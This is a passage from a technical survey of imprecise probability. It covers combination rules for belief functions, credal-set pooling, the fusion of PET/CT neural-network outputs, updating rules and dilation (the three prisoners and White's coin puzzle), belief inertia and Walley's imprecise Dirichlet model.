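Denœux (2007), in *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions*, considers the more fundamental of the rule's two limitations to be its requirement that the pieces of evidence be distinct, so that nothing is counted twice. The other limitation is conflict. Random samples with no members in common are distinct, but Dempster himself denied that the "opinions of different people based on overlapping experiences" are, and he found it hard to say what independence means in practice.

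Suppose two doctors know nothing about a patient and both quote the clinic's rates of 90% benign, 5% malignant and 5% artefact. Combining their reports with Dempster's rule gives a 99.4% probability of benign (0.81/0.815). The Bayesian formula divides by the prior and returns 90%, which is correct because neither doctor has added any information. Dempster's rule does not divide by the prior and treats it as one more source, so each doctor must report only what her own examination contributes, and someone must add the clinic's rates just once.

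Often nobody can say how much two sources overlap. Denœux designed his cautious rule for that case. It relies on simple mass functions, which put 1 − $w$ on one set and $w$ on the whole list. Betty's testimony is of this kind, with $w$ = 0.1. Smets had shown that any mass function with some mass on the whole list is a combination of simple ones in exactly one way, if we allow weights above 1. The weights come from the total mass $q(A)$ of all the sets that contain $A$:

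$$q(A) = \sum_{B \supseteq A} m(B), \qquad w(A) = \prod_{B \supseteq A} q(B)^{(-1)^{|B|-|A|+1}}$$

Dempster's rule multiplies the two sources' weights for each set, whereas the cautious rule keeps the smaller one:

$$w_{\text{Dempster}}(A) = w_1(A)\,w_2(A), \qquad w_{\text{cautious}}(A) = \min\{w_1(A), w_2(A)\}$$

Both rules then rebuild a mass function from the weights and rescale it. For Betty and Sally, multiplying gives a weight of 0.01 and a belief of 0.99, while taking the minimum gives a weight of 0.1 and leaves the belief at 0.9. The belief of 0.9 is right if Sally is only repeating what Betty told her, but 0.99 is right if she saw the tree herself, so the cautious rule discards evidence when the sources are independent.

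The cautious rule is associative, and combining a mass function with itself leaves it unchanged. Averaging has only the second property. But the cautious rule doesn't resolve conflict. It doesn't apply to Zadeh's original numbers, because neither doctor left any mass on the whole list. With the discounted versions, a and c get 0.471 each instead of 0.469, and b falls from 0.010 to 0.005, because the doctors' slight support for a tumour now counts once. The rule also behaves oddly when some weights exceed 1, because combining with a vacuous source then changes the result. Denœux says most mass functions in applications have no such weights.

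### Pooling credal sets

Two credal sets can be combined by intersection, which keeps only the distributions that both sources allow. If one source puts the probability of malignancy between 0.3 and 0.7 and another between 0.6 and 0.9, the intersection is 0.6 to 0.7. This is the right method if both intervals are correct bounds on the same probability. If one of them is wrong, the intersection may be empty, as it is for Zadeh's doctors, whose credal sets each contain a single, different distribution. A very small intersection is more dangerous than an empty one, because it can be mistaken for precise knowledge. Intervals of 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 intersect only at 0.5, so the combined result is an exact probability even though the sources almost contradict each other.

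The convex hull instead keeps every distribution that either source allows, together with all their weighted averages. It always exists. For Zadeh's doctors, it allows a and c any probability from 0 to 0.99 and fixes b at 0.01, which is close to Dubois and Prade's answer. But the hull is never narrower than the widest set it combines, so consulting more sources never reduces uncertainty. A single vacuous source makes the hull vacuous, whereas it would change nothing under Dempster's rule or intersection.

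Neither method lets independent evidence accumulate, so Betty's and Sally's reports together still give only the interval from 0.9 to 1. Raising the lower bound above 0.9 requires modelling how likely each woman's report is if the tree fell and if it did not, then updating a credal set on both reports.

### The cost of combination

Combining two mass functions with few sets is easy, but the work can double with every further report. A simple mass function assigns mass to two sets, so thirty of them produce about a billion combinations. If every source is reliable with probability 1/2, finding the mass of a set before rescaling means counting the combinations whose intersection is exactly that set. Orponen proved in *Dempster's rule of combination is #P-complete* (1990) that the general problem is as hard as any in #P, a class of counting problems the hardest of which have no known efficient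 method.

Dempster's rule can be computed efficiently when the evidence has a suitable structure. Shafer and Logan found an efficient algorithm for hierarchical evidence, in which any two sets are either nested or disjoint, as in a classification of diseases. *Using hierarchies to efficiently combine evidence with Dempster's rule of combination* (2022) shows that a program can quickly check whether evidence is hierarchical. Denœux's networks are also efficient, because they use mass functions that assign mass only to single answers and to the whole list. Combining two such functions yields another of the same kind, so the work grows only in proportion to the number of sources and answers.

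### Fusing sensors and models

For a system that fuses neural networks, computing time is the easiest of these problems to avoid. False exclusions are a greater risk. Networks rarely output an exact zero, but an overconfident network can output a number small enough to have nearly the same effect.

The lymphoma system mentioned earlier, which Huang, Ruan, Decazes and Denœux published in 2025, deals with this by learning the discounts. In a July 2026 lecture, Denœux described how it outlines tumours on PET scans, which show metabolic activity, and CT scans, which show anatomy. A separate network turns each kind of image into mass functions. The system then discounts the plausibility of each class by a learned reliability β and multiplies the results across the two kinds of image, as Dempster's rule does for the plausibilities of single answers:

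$$\mathrm{Pl}(\theta_k) \propto \prod_{t} \big[1 - \beta^t_k + \beta^t_k\, \mathrm{Pl}^t(\theta_k)\big]$$

In this formula $t$ is the kind of image and $\theta_k$ is a class. If the CT network gives "background" a plausibility of 0, its learned reliability of 0.863 for that class raises the plausibility to 0.137, so the PET evidence can still override it. PET has a reliability of 0.999 for background, so a plausibility of 0 from PET rises only to 0.001 and nearly rules the class out. The system learns these reliabilities from annotated scans, which answers the objection that nobody can choose discounts beforehand, at least for patients like those in the training data.

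On lymphoma scans, the system scored 0.811 on the Dice measure of overlap with a human expert's outline, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary network of the same type scored 0.770, and an ensemble of such networks scored 0.802. The system's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.045, compared with 0.056 for the ordinary network and 0.063 for the ensemble. On a brain-tumour benchmark with four kinds of MRI image and 570 test cases, it raised the mean Dice score from 0.877 to 0.893. The system's designers reported these figures themselves. The figures do not isolate the contribution of Dempster's rule, because none of the competing systems combined the same masses in another way. On the lymphoma scans, a single network that took both images as input and produced mass functions had already reached 0.805.

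Double counting is the hardest problem to remove. PET and CT scanners measure different things, so there is some reason to treat their evidence as distinct, although both networks learned from the same annotated patients. That reason does not apply to the members of a deep ensemble. If five of them each assign "malignant" a probability of 0.7 and "benign" 0.3, Dempster's rule raises 0.7 to 0.986. Averaging leaves it at 0.7, which is safer unless the five networks can be shown to err independently.

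## Updating on new evidence and the problem of dilation

After combining its sources, a system may learn a new fact, for example that the patch on a scan is not an artefact. With a single probability distribution, the only way to update is Bayes' rule, which removes the excluded answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. Lower and upper probabilities can be updated by several rules, which can give very different results.

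### Three rules for learning a fact

Let A be the event of interest and B the event that the system has learned. The generalised Bayes rule applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the credal set $\mathcal{M}$ and reports the lowest and highest results:

$$\underline{P}(A \mid B) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)}, \qquad \overline{P}(A \mid B) = \max_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(B)}$$

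Dempster's conditioning, the special case of Dempster's rule in which the second source puts all its mass on B, divides one upper probability by another. The geometric rule, which Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed in 1977 as an alternative, divides lower probabilities instead:

$$\text{Dempster: } \; \overline{P}(A \mid B) = \frac{\overline{P}(A \cap B)}{\overline{P}(B)} \qquad\qquad \text{Geometric: } \; \underline{P}(A \mid B) = \frac{\underline{P}(A \cap B)}{\underline{P}(B)}$$

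In both cases the other bound is 1 minus the corresponding figure for "not A". Gong and Meng compare Dempster's conditioning to a cookie cutter shaped like B. Dempster's rule trims every set that has mass to the part inside B, drops any set left empty, and rescales. The geometric rule keeps only the sets that lie wholly inside B.

The scan classifier assigns a mass of 0.5 to benign, 0.3 to "malignant or artefact" and 0.2 to the set of all three answers, so benign has an interval from 0.5 to 0.7. New evidence then rules out artefact.

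| Rule | What happens to the masses | New interval for benign |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | The rule considers every way of dividing them among single answers | 0.5 to 1 |
| Dempster | 0.5 on benign, 0.3 on malignant, 0.2 on "benign or malignant" | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Geometric | Only the 0.5 on benign survives, and it becomes 1 | exactly 1 |

The results differ mainly because of the 0.3 on "malignant or artefact". Dempster's conditioning assigns all of it to malignant. The generalised Bayes rule allows for that, but also for all of it having belonged to artefact, in which case conditioning removes it. The geometric rule discards it because the evidence behind it did not itself exclude an artefact. Gong and Meng prove that the generalised Bayes interval always contains the intervals from the other two rules, whenever all three are defined.

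### Two fair tosses

Under the generalised Bayes rule an interval can dilate, which means that it widens whatever the system learns. The simplest case is the pair of fair tosses with unknown dependence, where the probability p of two heads can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Write H₁ and T₁ for heads and tails on the first toss and H₂ for heads on the second. Then

$$P(H_2 \mid H_1) = \frac{p}{1/2} = 2p, \qquad P(H_2 \mid T_1) = \frac{1/2 - p}{1/2} = 1 - 2p$$

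As p runs from 0 to 1/2, both expressions take every value between 0 and 1, which is why either result of the first toss turns the exact 1/2 for the second into a vacuous interval. In general, an experiment dilates A if, for every possible result B,

$$\underline{P}(A \mid B) < \underline{P}(A) \le \overline{P}(A) < \overline{P}(A \mid B)$$

Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld pointed out dilation to I. J. Good, who had argued in 1967 that free information is always worth having before a decision. Good replied in print in 1974. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of the effect.

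Each distribution in the set is unremarkable on its own. If p is 0.45, heads on the second toss has probability 0.9 after heads and 0.1 after tails, and these average to 1/2. The problem arises because p is unknown, a point Constantinos Goutis made in a comment printed with Wasserman and Seidenfeld's *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (1994). In his view, dilation reveals uncertainty rather than creating it, since the uncertainty about how the two tosses are related was there from the start but doesn't affect the probability of heads on the second toss alone.

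Gong and Meng describe a clinical trial that makes this easier to accept. Two patients, Oreta and Tang, will receive treatments I and II, and a fair draw decides who gets which. Because the draw is fair, the probability that Oreta improves more than Tang is 1/2. Once the draw assigns treatment I to Tang, its fairness no longer fixes that probability. Nobody knows which treatment is better, so the probability could now be anything from 0 to 1.

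### The three prisoners

Adam, Brian and Carl are awaiting execution. The authorities have chosen one of them at random for parole but have not announced the name. Adam asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die, and the guard truthfully says "Brian". What is Adam's chance of parole now?

The guard had no choice if Carl is the one to be paroled, since he could name only Brian. If Adam is to be paroled, the guard could have named either man. Let δ be the probability that he names Brian in that case. The puzzle does not specify it. By Bayes' rule,

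$$P(\text{Adam lives} \mid \text{guard names Brian}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{3}\delta}{\tfrac{1}{3}\delta + \tfrac{1}{3}} = \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}$$

The generalised Bayes rule lets δ range from 0 to 1, which gives an interval from 0 to 1/2 for Adam's chance. Many people assume that the guard would choose at random, which makes δ 1/2 and keeps Adam's chance at 1/3, but nothing in the story supports this assumption.

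The other two rules use the masses, which are 1/3 each on "Carl lives and the guard names Brian", "Brian lives and the guard names Carl", and "Adam lives", which leaves open whom the guard names. Dempster's conditioning narrows this last set to "Adam lives and the guard names Brian" and keeps its whole mass. Adam and Carl then have equal masses, so Adam's chance of living is exactly 1/2. The geometric rule drops the "Adam lives" set because part of it lies outside "the guard names Brian". Only Carl's mass remains, so Adam's chance is exactly 0.

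If the guard had said "Carl", each rule would have given Adam the same result. So whichever name the guard says, Adam's chance dilates from 1/3 to the interval from 0 to 1/2 under the generalised Bayes rule, rises to 1/2 under Dempster's conditioning, and falls to 0 under the geometric rule.

Someone whose probability for an event is certain to rise can be exploited. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if Adam lives. Someone who follows Dempster's conditioning values it at 1/3 before the guard speaks, so she will sell it for 0.35. Whatever the guard says, she will then value it at 1/2 and buy it back for 0.45, which leaves her with no ticket and a loss of 0.10. Under the geometric rule, she would buy the ticket for 0.30 and afterwards sell it for 0.05. Both are sure losses of the kind de Finetti described, but with bets made at two different times.

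Gong and Meng trace the mistake to δ. Dempster's conditioning gives 1/2 after "Brian" only if the guard was certain to name Brian when Adam was to live, and 1/2 after "Carl" only if he was certain to name Carl in that case, but the same guard can't have been certain to do both.

The generalised Bayes rule never produces a sure loss, because the results of an experiment can't all push the lower probability of A above its old upper probability. Under any distribution in the credal set, the prior probability of A is an average of its probabilities after the various results, so these can't all be higher than the prior. The rule does have the milder fault that its intervals can mislead when read side by side. Adam's chance reaches 1/2 after "Brian" only when δ is 1, and after "Carl" only when δ is 0, so it can't be 1/2 in both cases, as a reader might think. If his chance is x after "Brian", it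 must be (1 − 2x)/(2 − 3x) after "Carl", so a chance of 1/2 after "Brian" means a chance of 0 after "Carl".

Dilation doesn't always prevent a decision. Suppose Adam, having heard "Brian", may swap fates with Carl. This is the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant may switch doors after the host has opened a losing one. Carl's chance lies between 1/2 and 1 and Adam's between 0 and 1/2, so swapping can't lower Adam's chance, whatever δ is.

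### The boxer, the wrestler and the coin

Andrew Gelman posed a harder puzzle in 2006. The world's greatest boxer will fight the world's greatest wrestler, and nobody has any idea who will win. Someone also tosses a fair coin. A witness to both events then reports only that the coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won.

Half the mass is on "heads, and either man wins" and half on "tails, and either man wins". Dempster's conditioning reduces these sets to "heads and the boxer wins" and "tails and the wrestler wins", each with mass 1/2.

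| | Before the report | Generalised Bayes rule | Dempster's conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin landed heads | 1/2 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |
| The boxer won | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1/2 |

The opposite report, that heads went with a win for the wrestler, leads to the same figures. The geometric rule gives no answer, because neither set lies inside the reported event and it would have to divide by zero. (The generalised Bayes rule needs a small repair for a similar reason: it has to leave out distributions that give the report a probability of 0.)

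The generalised Bayes rule therefore makes the coin's probability as imprecise as the fight's, whereas Dempster's conditioning makes both precise. Gong and Meng find the second result just as unsettling, and call it contraction, meaning that the interval narrows whatever one learns. They ask why, if every possible report would rule out the same values, we hadn't ruled them out already. The generalised Bayes rule can't cause contraction, but it has the drawback of leaving a vacuous interval vacuous.

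Dempster's conditioning can also cause dilation. Gong and Meng imagine a pre-election poll that asks people which of two candidates they support and which party they identify with. In their invented figures, 40% answer both questions, 20% give only their vote, 20% only their party, and 20% neither, with every group split evenly. One candidate's support is then between 0.30 and 0.70. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes the interval to 0.17 to 0.83 under the generalised Bayes rule, 0.29 to 0.71 under Dempster's conditioning, and 0.33 to 0.67 under the geometric rule. Dempster's conditioning therefore widens the interval, while the geometric rule narrows it. More generally, Gong and Meng prove for 2-monotone lower probabilities that if an experiment with two results dilates an event under one of these two rules, it contracts the event under the other.

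### When dilation occurs

Dilation depends on uncertainty about whether two events go together or exclude each other. A convenient measure of how A and B are related under a distribution P is

$$S_P(A,B) = \frac{P(A \cap B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}$$

The ratio of the probability that two events both occur to the product of their separate probabilities is 1 if the events are independent, above 1 if each makes the other more likely, and below 1 if each makes the other less likely. For heads on both tosses of a fair coin, this ratio is 4p, where p is the probability of two heads. The credal set includes values of p below, equal to and above 1/4, so it contains all three cases.

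Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved that this is typical. If an experiment dilates A, the credal set must contain a distribution under which A and the result are independent. The distributions that give A its lowest probability after a result must have S below 1, and those that give A its highest must have S above 1. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Seidenfeld and Wasserman also found that dilation is certain if, for every result, S is below 1 for at least one of the distributions that give A its lowest probability before the experiment, and above 1 for at least one of those that give A its highest. The two tosses meet this condition because every distribution in their credal set gives the second toss the same probability, 1/2.

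It follows that if someone knows two events are independent under every distribution she considers possible, learning about one cannot dilate her interval for the other. But Wasserman and Seidenfeld also showed that nobody who uses intervals can avoid dilation entirely, as long as there are fair coins. Suppose "malignant" has an interval from 0.3 to 0.7, and a doctor tosses a fair coin that has nothing to do with the patient. Let F be the event that the coin lands heads and the growth is malignant, or that it lands tails and the growth is not. Before the toss, F has a probability of exactly 1/2 however likely malignancy is. Once the doctor sees heads, F is equivalent to "malignant", and once she sees tails, it is equivalent to "not malignant". Either way, the interval for F widens to 0.3–0.7. For intervals that don't straddle 1/2, adding a second coin with a suitable bias also produces dilation.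 In this example it is hard to see what else the doctor should think, because once she knows how the coin landed, F depends only on whether the growth is malignant.

Dilation also occurs in standard statistical models. A robust Bayesian may give a distribution P 90% of the weight and let the remaining 10% go to any distribution. If two events are independent under P and each has probability 1/2, the probability interval for one of them widens from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59 after learning whether or not the other occurred, whichever the outcome. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that in such models independence under P guarantees dilation, however small the untrusted share is. For symmetrical neighbourhoods of the uniform distribution, whether dilation occurs depends on the set's shape, not its size. The only such neighbourhoods that never dilate are those made up of all densities whose highest value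 is at most some fixed multiple of their lowest.

Ordinary data about an unknown rate cause less dilation. Suppose an analyst divides the possible malignancy rates into ten equal bands and gives each a probability of exactly 0.1, but says nothing about how the probability is spread within a band. Wasserman and Seidenfeld analyse this kind of model. The next patient's diagnosis dilates the probabilities of only the two middle bands. The probability of the 40% to 50% band goes from 0.1 to a range of 0.07–0.11 if the patient's growth is malignant, and to 0.09–0.13 if it is not. Finer bands make the effect smaller. Wasserman and Seidenfeld admitted in 1994 that they had no measure of how often dilation affects the events people care about. They advised that robust Bayesians "should not worry" about dilation but should not dismiss it either.

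In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler tried to replace these partial results with one exact condition. They looked at the distributions that give A its lowest or highest probability after a result, or come close to doing so. They claimed that dilation occurs exactly when, for every result, the distributions near the lowest probability all have S below 1 and those near the highest all have S above 1.

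Half of this is right. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, confirm that dilation implies the condition but show that the condition doesn't imply dilation. Their counterexample uses two distributions and the mixtures of them:

| | Probability of A beforehand | After result 1 | After result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution P₀ | 5/8 | 3/11 | 12/13 |
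| Distribution P₁ | 1/4 | 5/6 | 1/18 |

Result 1 lowers the probability of A under P₀ and raises it under P₁, and result 2 does the reverse, as the condition requires. The interval for A is 0.25 to 0.625 beforehand. After result 2 it widens at both ends, to 0.06 to 0.92. After result 1 it is 0.27 to 0.83, which does not contain the original interval because the lower bound has risen, so there is no dilation. The proof needed a distribution whose probability for A after the result was close to the lower bound, but it used one whose probability for A beforehand was close to that bound. This error does not affect an exact condition that Wasserman and Seidenfeld had given for experiments with two results.

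The opposite of dilation, in which every result of an experiment narrows the probability interval, has had less attention. Gong and Meng call this contraction. Caprio and Seidenfeld (2023), in *Constriction for Sets of Probabilities*, call it constriction because logicians already use "contraction" for giving up a belief. They prove that it can't occur under the generalised Bayes rule if the experiment has finitely many results, but it can occur with infinitely many. Suppose the probability of A lies strictly between 0.4 and 0.6. One can then construct an experiment in which every result makes the probability exact, each at a different fraction between 0.4 and 0.6. These fractions come arbitrarily close to both end points, so the results taken together rule out nothing.

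Constriction, on the other hand, is easy to produce without new evidence. Caprio and Seidenfeld list several familiar procedures that do this, including averaging the opinions of several experts into a single distribution and applying the principle of maximum entropy, which picks the most evenly spread distribution that fits the known constraints. Each replaces an interval with a number inside it, so a narrower interval does not prove that anyone knows more.

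### White's coin puzzle

The philosopher Roger White turned dilation into the best-known objection to imprecise probabilities. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, give a clear version with two coins. The first coin is fair and has heads and tails. The other has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias. Someone tosses both out of your sight and tells you either that they match (heads with black, or tails with grey) or that they don't. Let β be the unknown probability of black. Even if you are sure that the tosses are independent,

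$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{match}) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\beta}{\tfrac{1}{2}\beta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\beta)} = \beta$$

After "no match", the probability of heads is 1 − β. If β can be anything from 0 to 1, your probability for heads dilates from 1/2 to the vacuous interval [0, 1], whichever report you receive.

White finds this absurd, because you know that the first coin is fair, and hearing that it matches something you know nothing about shouldn't tell you anything about it. More formally, two principles conflict here. David Lewis's Principal Principle requires you to align your probabilities with known chances, so you should give heads 1/2. Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle requires you to defer to the opinion you know you will hold later. You know that you will be wholly undecided about heads, whatever you hear, so it seems you should be undecided now. Topey concludes in *Coin flips,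 credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of imprecision must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or admit that the rational probability in White's case is precise.

James Joyce replied in 2011 that the report is strong evidence about the first coin, even for someone who knows nothing about the second. The formula supports this. If you knew that the second coin landed black 90% of the time, "match" would make heads 90% likely. The report leaves heads at 1/2 only if β is 1/2, so if you insist on 1/2, you are assuming that the second coin is fair, which you don't know. This seems to me decisive against White's first complaint, because it uses only Bayes' rule.

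The appeal to Reflection is harder to answer, but it treats the opinions after "match" and "no match" as one because their intervals have the same end points. Each value of β gives heads probability β after "match" and 1 − β after "no match", so if β is 0.9, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. The two reports are equally likely, so these probabilities average to 1/2 whatever β is. Every distribution in the set therefore satisfies Reflection. The violation appears only when the set is reduced to an interval, which omits how the two cases are linked. Eva and Stern note that Reflection can be extended to imprecise probabilities in several ways, only some of which produce the conflict.

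Pedersen and Wheeler agree with Joyce that the first coin and the report are dependent, but also with White that the report may still be irrelevant to your estimate. With a single distribution these claims would contradict each other, but with a set of distributions "irrelevant" can mean just that the lower and upper probabilities stay the same. Someone who knows that the report is irrelevant should build this into her set, and Pedersen and Wheeler call dilation "improper" when it results from failing to do so. But it is unclear where such knowledge would come from. If the tosses are independent under every distribution in the set, then by the formula above, the report can be irrelevant only when β is 1/2.

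Eva and Stern show that the problem remains if you replace numerical probabilities with comparative judgements, such as being at least as confident of one thing as of another. Suppose you are equally confident of heads and tails for a fair coin, but have no view on how likely black is compared with grey for a mystery coin. Once you learn that the coins match, heads is true exactly when black is, so you can't keep a view about one and have none about the other. You must either lose your opinion about the fair coin or gain one about the mystery coin. The generalised Bayes rule gives the first result, and Dempster's conditioning gives the second in Gelman's puzzle, which has the same structure.

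### How the evidence came about

Gong and Meng conclude that each rule contains a hidden assumption about how the evidence came about. The witness in Gelman's puzzle may have seen the toss and the fight and happened to notice that heads went with a win for the boxer. Then we know nothing about how the two are connected, and the generalised Bayes answer is reasonable. Or he may somehow have known that the coin decides the fight. In that case the boxer has an even chance of winning, and Dempster's answer of 1/2 is right. Under this second reading, "heads goes with the wrestler" would have been a different law rather than another possible result of the same experiment, so we shouldn't average over the two reports, and the usual argument against contraction does not apply.

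Shafer argued in 1985 that conditioning makes sense only with a protocol, a statement of what one could have learned as well as what one did learn. In the prisoners' story, the protocol is that the guard must name Brian or Carl, and δ is the part that the story leaves out. A single distribution has to include such details, so Bayes' rule is enough, but an imprecise model may omit them, in which case the updating rule implicitly fills them in.

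How bad an anomaly is also depends on what the intervals mean. If they are bounds on a true probability, Gong and Meng find dilation troubling, because inference is supposed to tighten bounds. A sure loss may be tolerable in this case, because two valid confidence intervals from the same data can fail to overlap. If the intervals are betting prices, a sure loss is troubling and dilation may be tolerable. Someone who would pay 0.49 for a ticket on the second toss will pay nothing for it after seeing the first, but she also won't sell it for less than 1, so nobody can trade with her in a way that guarantees she loses money.

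Gong and Meng say that users of imprecise probabilities must "accept intrinsic contradictions". Wheeler objects. Avoiding sure loss is a basic principle of the theory of lower previsions, so Dempster's conditioning and the geometric rule are ruled out unless they are guaranteed to do no harm. Only dilation remains, and Wheeler thinks it looks paradoxical because people reason as if two events were independent when the model does not include that assumption.

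Wheeler's reply is persuasive for anyone who reads the intervals as prices or as bounds on a probability. It is less persuasive against Shafer and Smets, who read belief functions in neither way. The three prisoners problem is still a difficulty for them, because Dempster's conditioning yields 1/2 whichever answer the guard gives, even though the masses describe the guard's options correctly. Wheeler agrees with Gong and Meng that dilation is a useful warning of something unsettled in the model, which more data of the same kind may not resolve.

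A remaining worry is that a person who expects dilation might pay not to see the evidence. Wheeler answers that this depends on how she makes decisions with intervals, and that under some decision rules free information never leaves her worse off in expectation. He would keep the generalised Bayes rule and choose the decision rule carefully, though he concedes that no decision rule is clearly best.

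## Learning from a state of complete ignorance

The generalised Bayes rule avoids sure losses, but if a classifier starts with a vacuous credal set, the rule leaves the set vacuous however much data arrives. Levi and Walley both knew of this problem, which philosophers now call belief inertia.

### Why the interval never moves

If a credal set contains every prior over a coin's unknown bias, its probability interval for heads on the next toss stays at 0 to 1 after any number of tosses. Some of these priors are Beta(a, b) distributions, which act as if a heads and b tails had already been observed. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the flat prior Beta(1, 1) gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss. But Beta(10,000, 990,000) has only moved from 0.01 to 0.0105, and its mirror image from 0.99 to 0.9895. More tosses would shift both further, but the set also contains priors that need a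 thousand times as many tosses to shift as far. For any run of tosses, some priors keep the prediction near 0 and others keep it near 1. Bradley points out that each Beta prior would eventually converge on the true bias by itself. The set as a whole doesn't converge, because there is no limit to how slowly its priors do.

James Joyce accepts this result. In his view, someone who knows nothing about the coin also has no idea how the tosses should change her opinion. Bradley agrees about complete ignorance, since nobody can say what proposition A implies about proposition B without knowing what either stands for. But someone who knows she is watching repeated tosses of one coin is not that ignorant, and she ought to be able to learn from them.

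Joyce also described a possible repair, without endorsing it. It keeps only priors whose starting probability of heads is within some range, say 0.1 to 0.9, and that don't rule out any range of biases. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, proves that this fails. For example, Beta(625, 4,000) starts at 0.135 and reaches 0.2 after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Whatever the data, the set contains a similar prior for every other value between 0.1 and 0.9, so the final interval is never narrower than the first. Vallinder then suggests limiting the ratio between a and b in Beta(a, b). But this is the same restriction in another form, since a maximum ratio of 9 to 1 also keeps the starting probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and it admits Beta(625, 4,000). The limit needs to be on the sum a + b, which determines how slowly a prior responds to data.

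### From one coin to every belief

Vallinder argues that inertia affects almost everything a person believes if she uses credal sets for Joyce's reason, to avoid going beyond the evidence. Vallinder assumes that her set must contain exactly the distributions compatible with her evidence, that compatibility is objective, and that having no evidence rules out very few distributions. Vallinder allows some constraints, such as Lewis's Principal Principle, but nearly all of them apply only once the person has learned something, such as the chance of rain. Before she has any evidence, every proposition that could be true or false has an interval from 0 to 1.

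She could narrow an interval by learning the chance of the event, but she would need other knowledge to learn that chance. For example, a symmetrical coin has an even chance of heads only if its size and the time of day make no difference. The claim that they make no difference is about physics, and her interval for it also started at 0 to 1. Vallinder concludes that she must remain maximally imprecise about every proposition that her evidence doesn't logically settle. She can still make a few comparisons, such as that four heads in a row are more probable than five.

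This conclusion is unacceptable, so at least one assumption must be rejected. The weakest is that the set must contain every compatible distribution. An engineer who builds a classifier is not committed to this assumption, and Vallinder agrees that the argument does not refute credal sets in general. But an engineer who leaves out some priors has to explain why. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects that if someone narrows the interval from [0, 1] to [δ, 1 − δ], no evidence determines δ.

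### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model limits stubbornness directly. With two possible outcomes, it uses every Beta prior for which a + b equals a fixed number s. (Dirichlet distributions extend the Beta family to longer lists of answers.) If an outcome has occurred n times in N trials, its lower and upper probabilities for the next trial are

$$\underline{P} = \frac{n}{N+s}, \qquad \overline{P} = \frac{n+s}{N+s}$$

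Before any data, the interval is 0 to 1. After 7 successes in 10 trials with s = 2, it is 7/12 to 9/12, or 0.583 to 0.75. After 700 in 1,000, it is 0.699 to 0.701. The lower bound is the success rate if s additional unseen trials had all failed, and the upper bound is the rate if they had all succeeded.

The model's interval also doesn't depend on how finely the possible outcomes are divided. A flat prior gives success a probability of 8/12 if there are two possible outcomes, but 8/13 if someone splits "failure" into two kinds. The model gives an interval from 0.583 to 0.75 in both cases, because its formula doesn't include the number of outcomes. Bradley reports that no single distribution can have this property in general.

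The choice of s matters when data are scarce. For the same ten trials, s = 1 gives a probability range of 0.64 to 0.73, and s = 10 gives 0.35 to 0.85. Bradley thinks the choice depends on how much epistemic risk a person will accept. Someone could decide, for instance, that ten successes in ten trials should justify a lower probability of at least 5/6, which requires s to be at most 2. Setting s this way makes the choice explicit, but two people with the same evidence may still choose different values.

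Choosing a value for s also expresses an opinion about the world. With s = 2, the lower probability that the first two tosses will match is 2/3 before anyone has tossed the coin. With s = 10, it is only 0.55. A low s expresses confidence that successive cases will be alike, which is why the model learns quickly from them. Walley calls such a state near-ignorance because the priors are vacuous about the next outcome but not about everything.

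### When observations may be wrong

Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, found that this kind of learning depends on perfect observation. Suppose a clinic wants to know the proportion θ of patients who have a disease, using a test with a false-positive rate ε₁ and a false-negative rate ε₂. Then

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \theta) = (1-\varepsilon_2)\,\theta + \varepsilon_1(1-\theta)$$

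If both error rates are above zero, a positive result is possible even when θ is 0, and a negative one even when θ is 1. Piatti and colleagues prove that the interval for the next patient then stays at 0 to 1, no matter how many patients the clinic tests or how small the error rates are. The theorem covers every near-ignorance set of priors, not only Walley's.

This happens because the set includes priors that put almost all their weight near θ = 0. With a perfect test, a single positive result rules out θ = 0, so these priors must shift their weight away from it. With 1% error rates, seven positives in ten tests are about 200 billion times less probable at θ = 0 than at θ = 0.7, but they are still possible. A near-ignorance set includes priors that give the higher proportions arbitrarily little weight, so some of them will stay concentrated near 0 even after these results.

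This is a serious problem in practice, since biopsies and human labels are sometimes wrong. With a single ordinary prior, an engineer can safely ignore a very small error rate. With Walley's set, including that error rate in the model widens the interval from 0.583–0.75 to 0–1. Piatti and colleagues recommend starting from more than near-ignorance. For example, one could keep s = 2 but use only priors whose starting probability is between 0.05 and 0.95. Ten perfect observations with seven successes then give 0.59 to 0.74, and rare errors barely change this interval. But the interval no longer starts out vacuous, and the result again depends on how the list of answers is divided. With more than 20 answers, lower bounds of 0.05 on each would add up to more than 1.

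### Discarding what the data make implausible

Another approach changes the updating rule, so that stubborn priors drop out when they predict badly. Vallinder considers discarding every prior that gave the observed data less than some fixed probability. This might leave no priors at all, and the result can depend on the order in which the evidence arrives. A relative threshold avoids the first problem, and applying it to all the data together avoids the second. It compares each candidate h with the best one, using the likelihood L(h), which is the probability that h gave to the data:

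$$\text{keep } h \text{ if } \quad \frac{L(h)}{\max_{h'} L(h')} \ge \alpha$$

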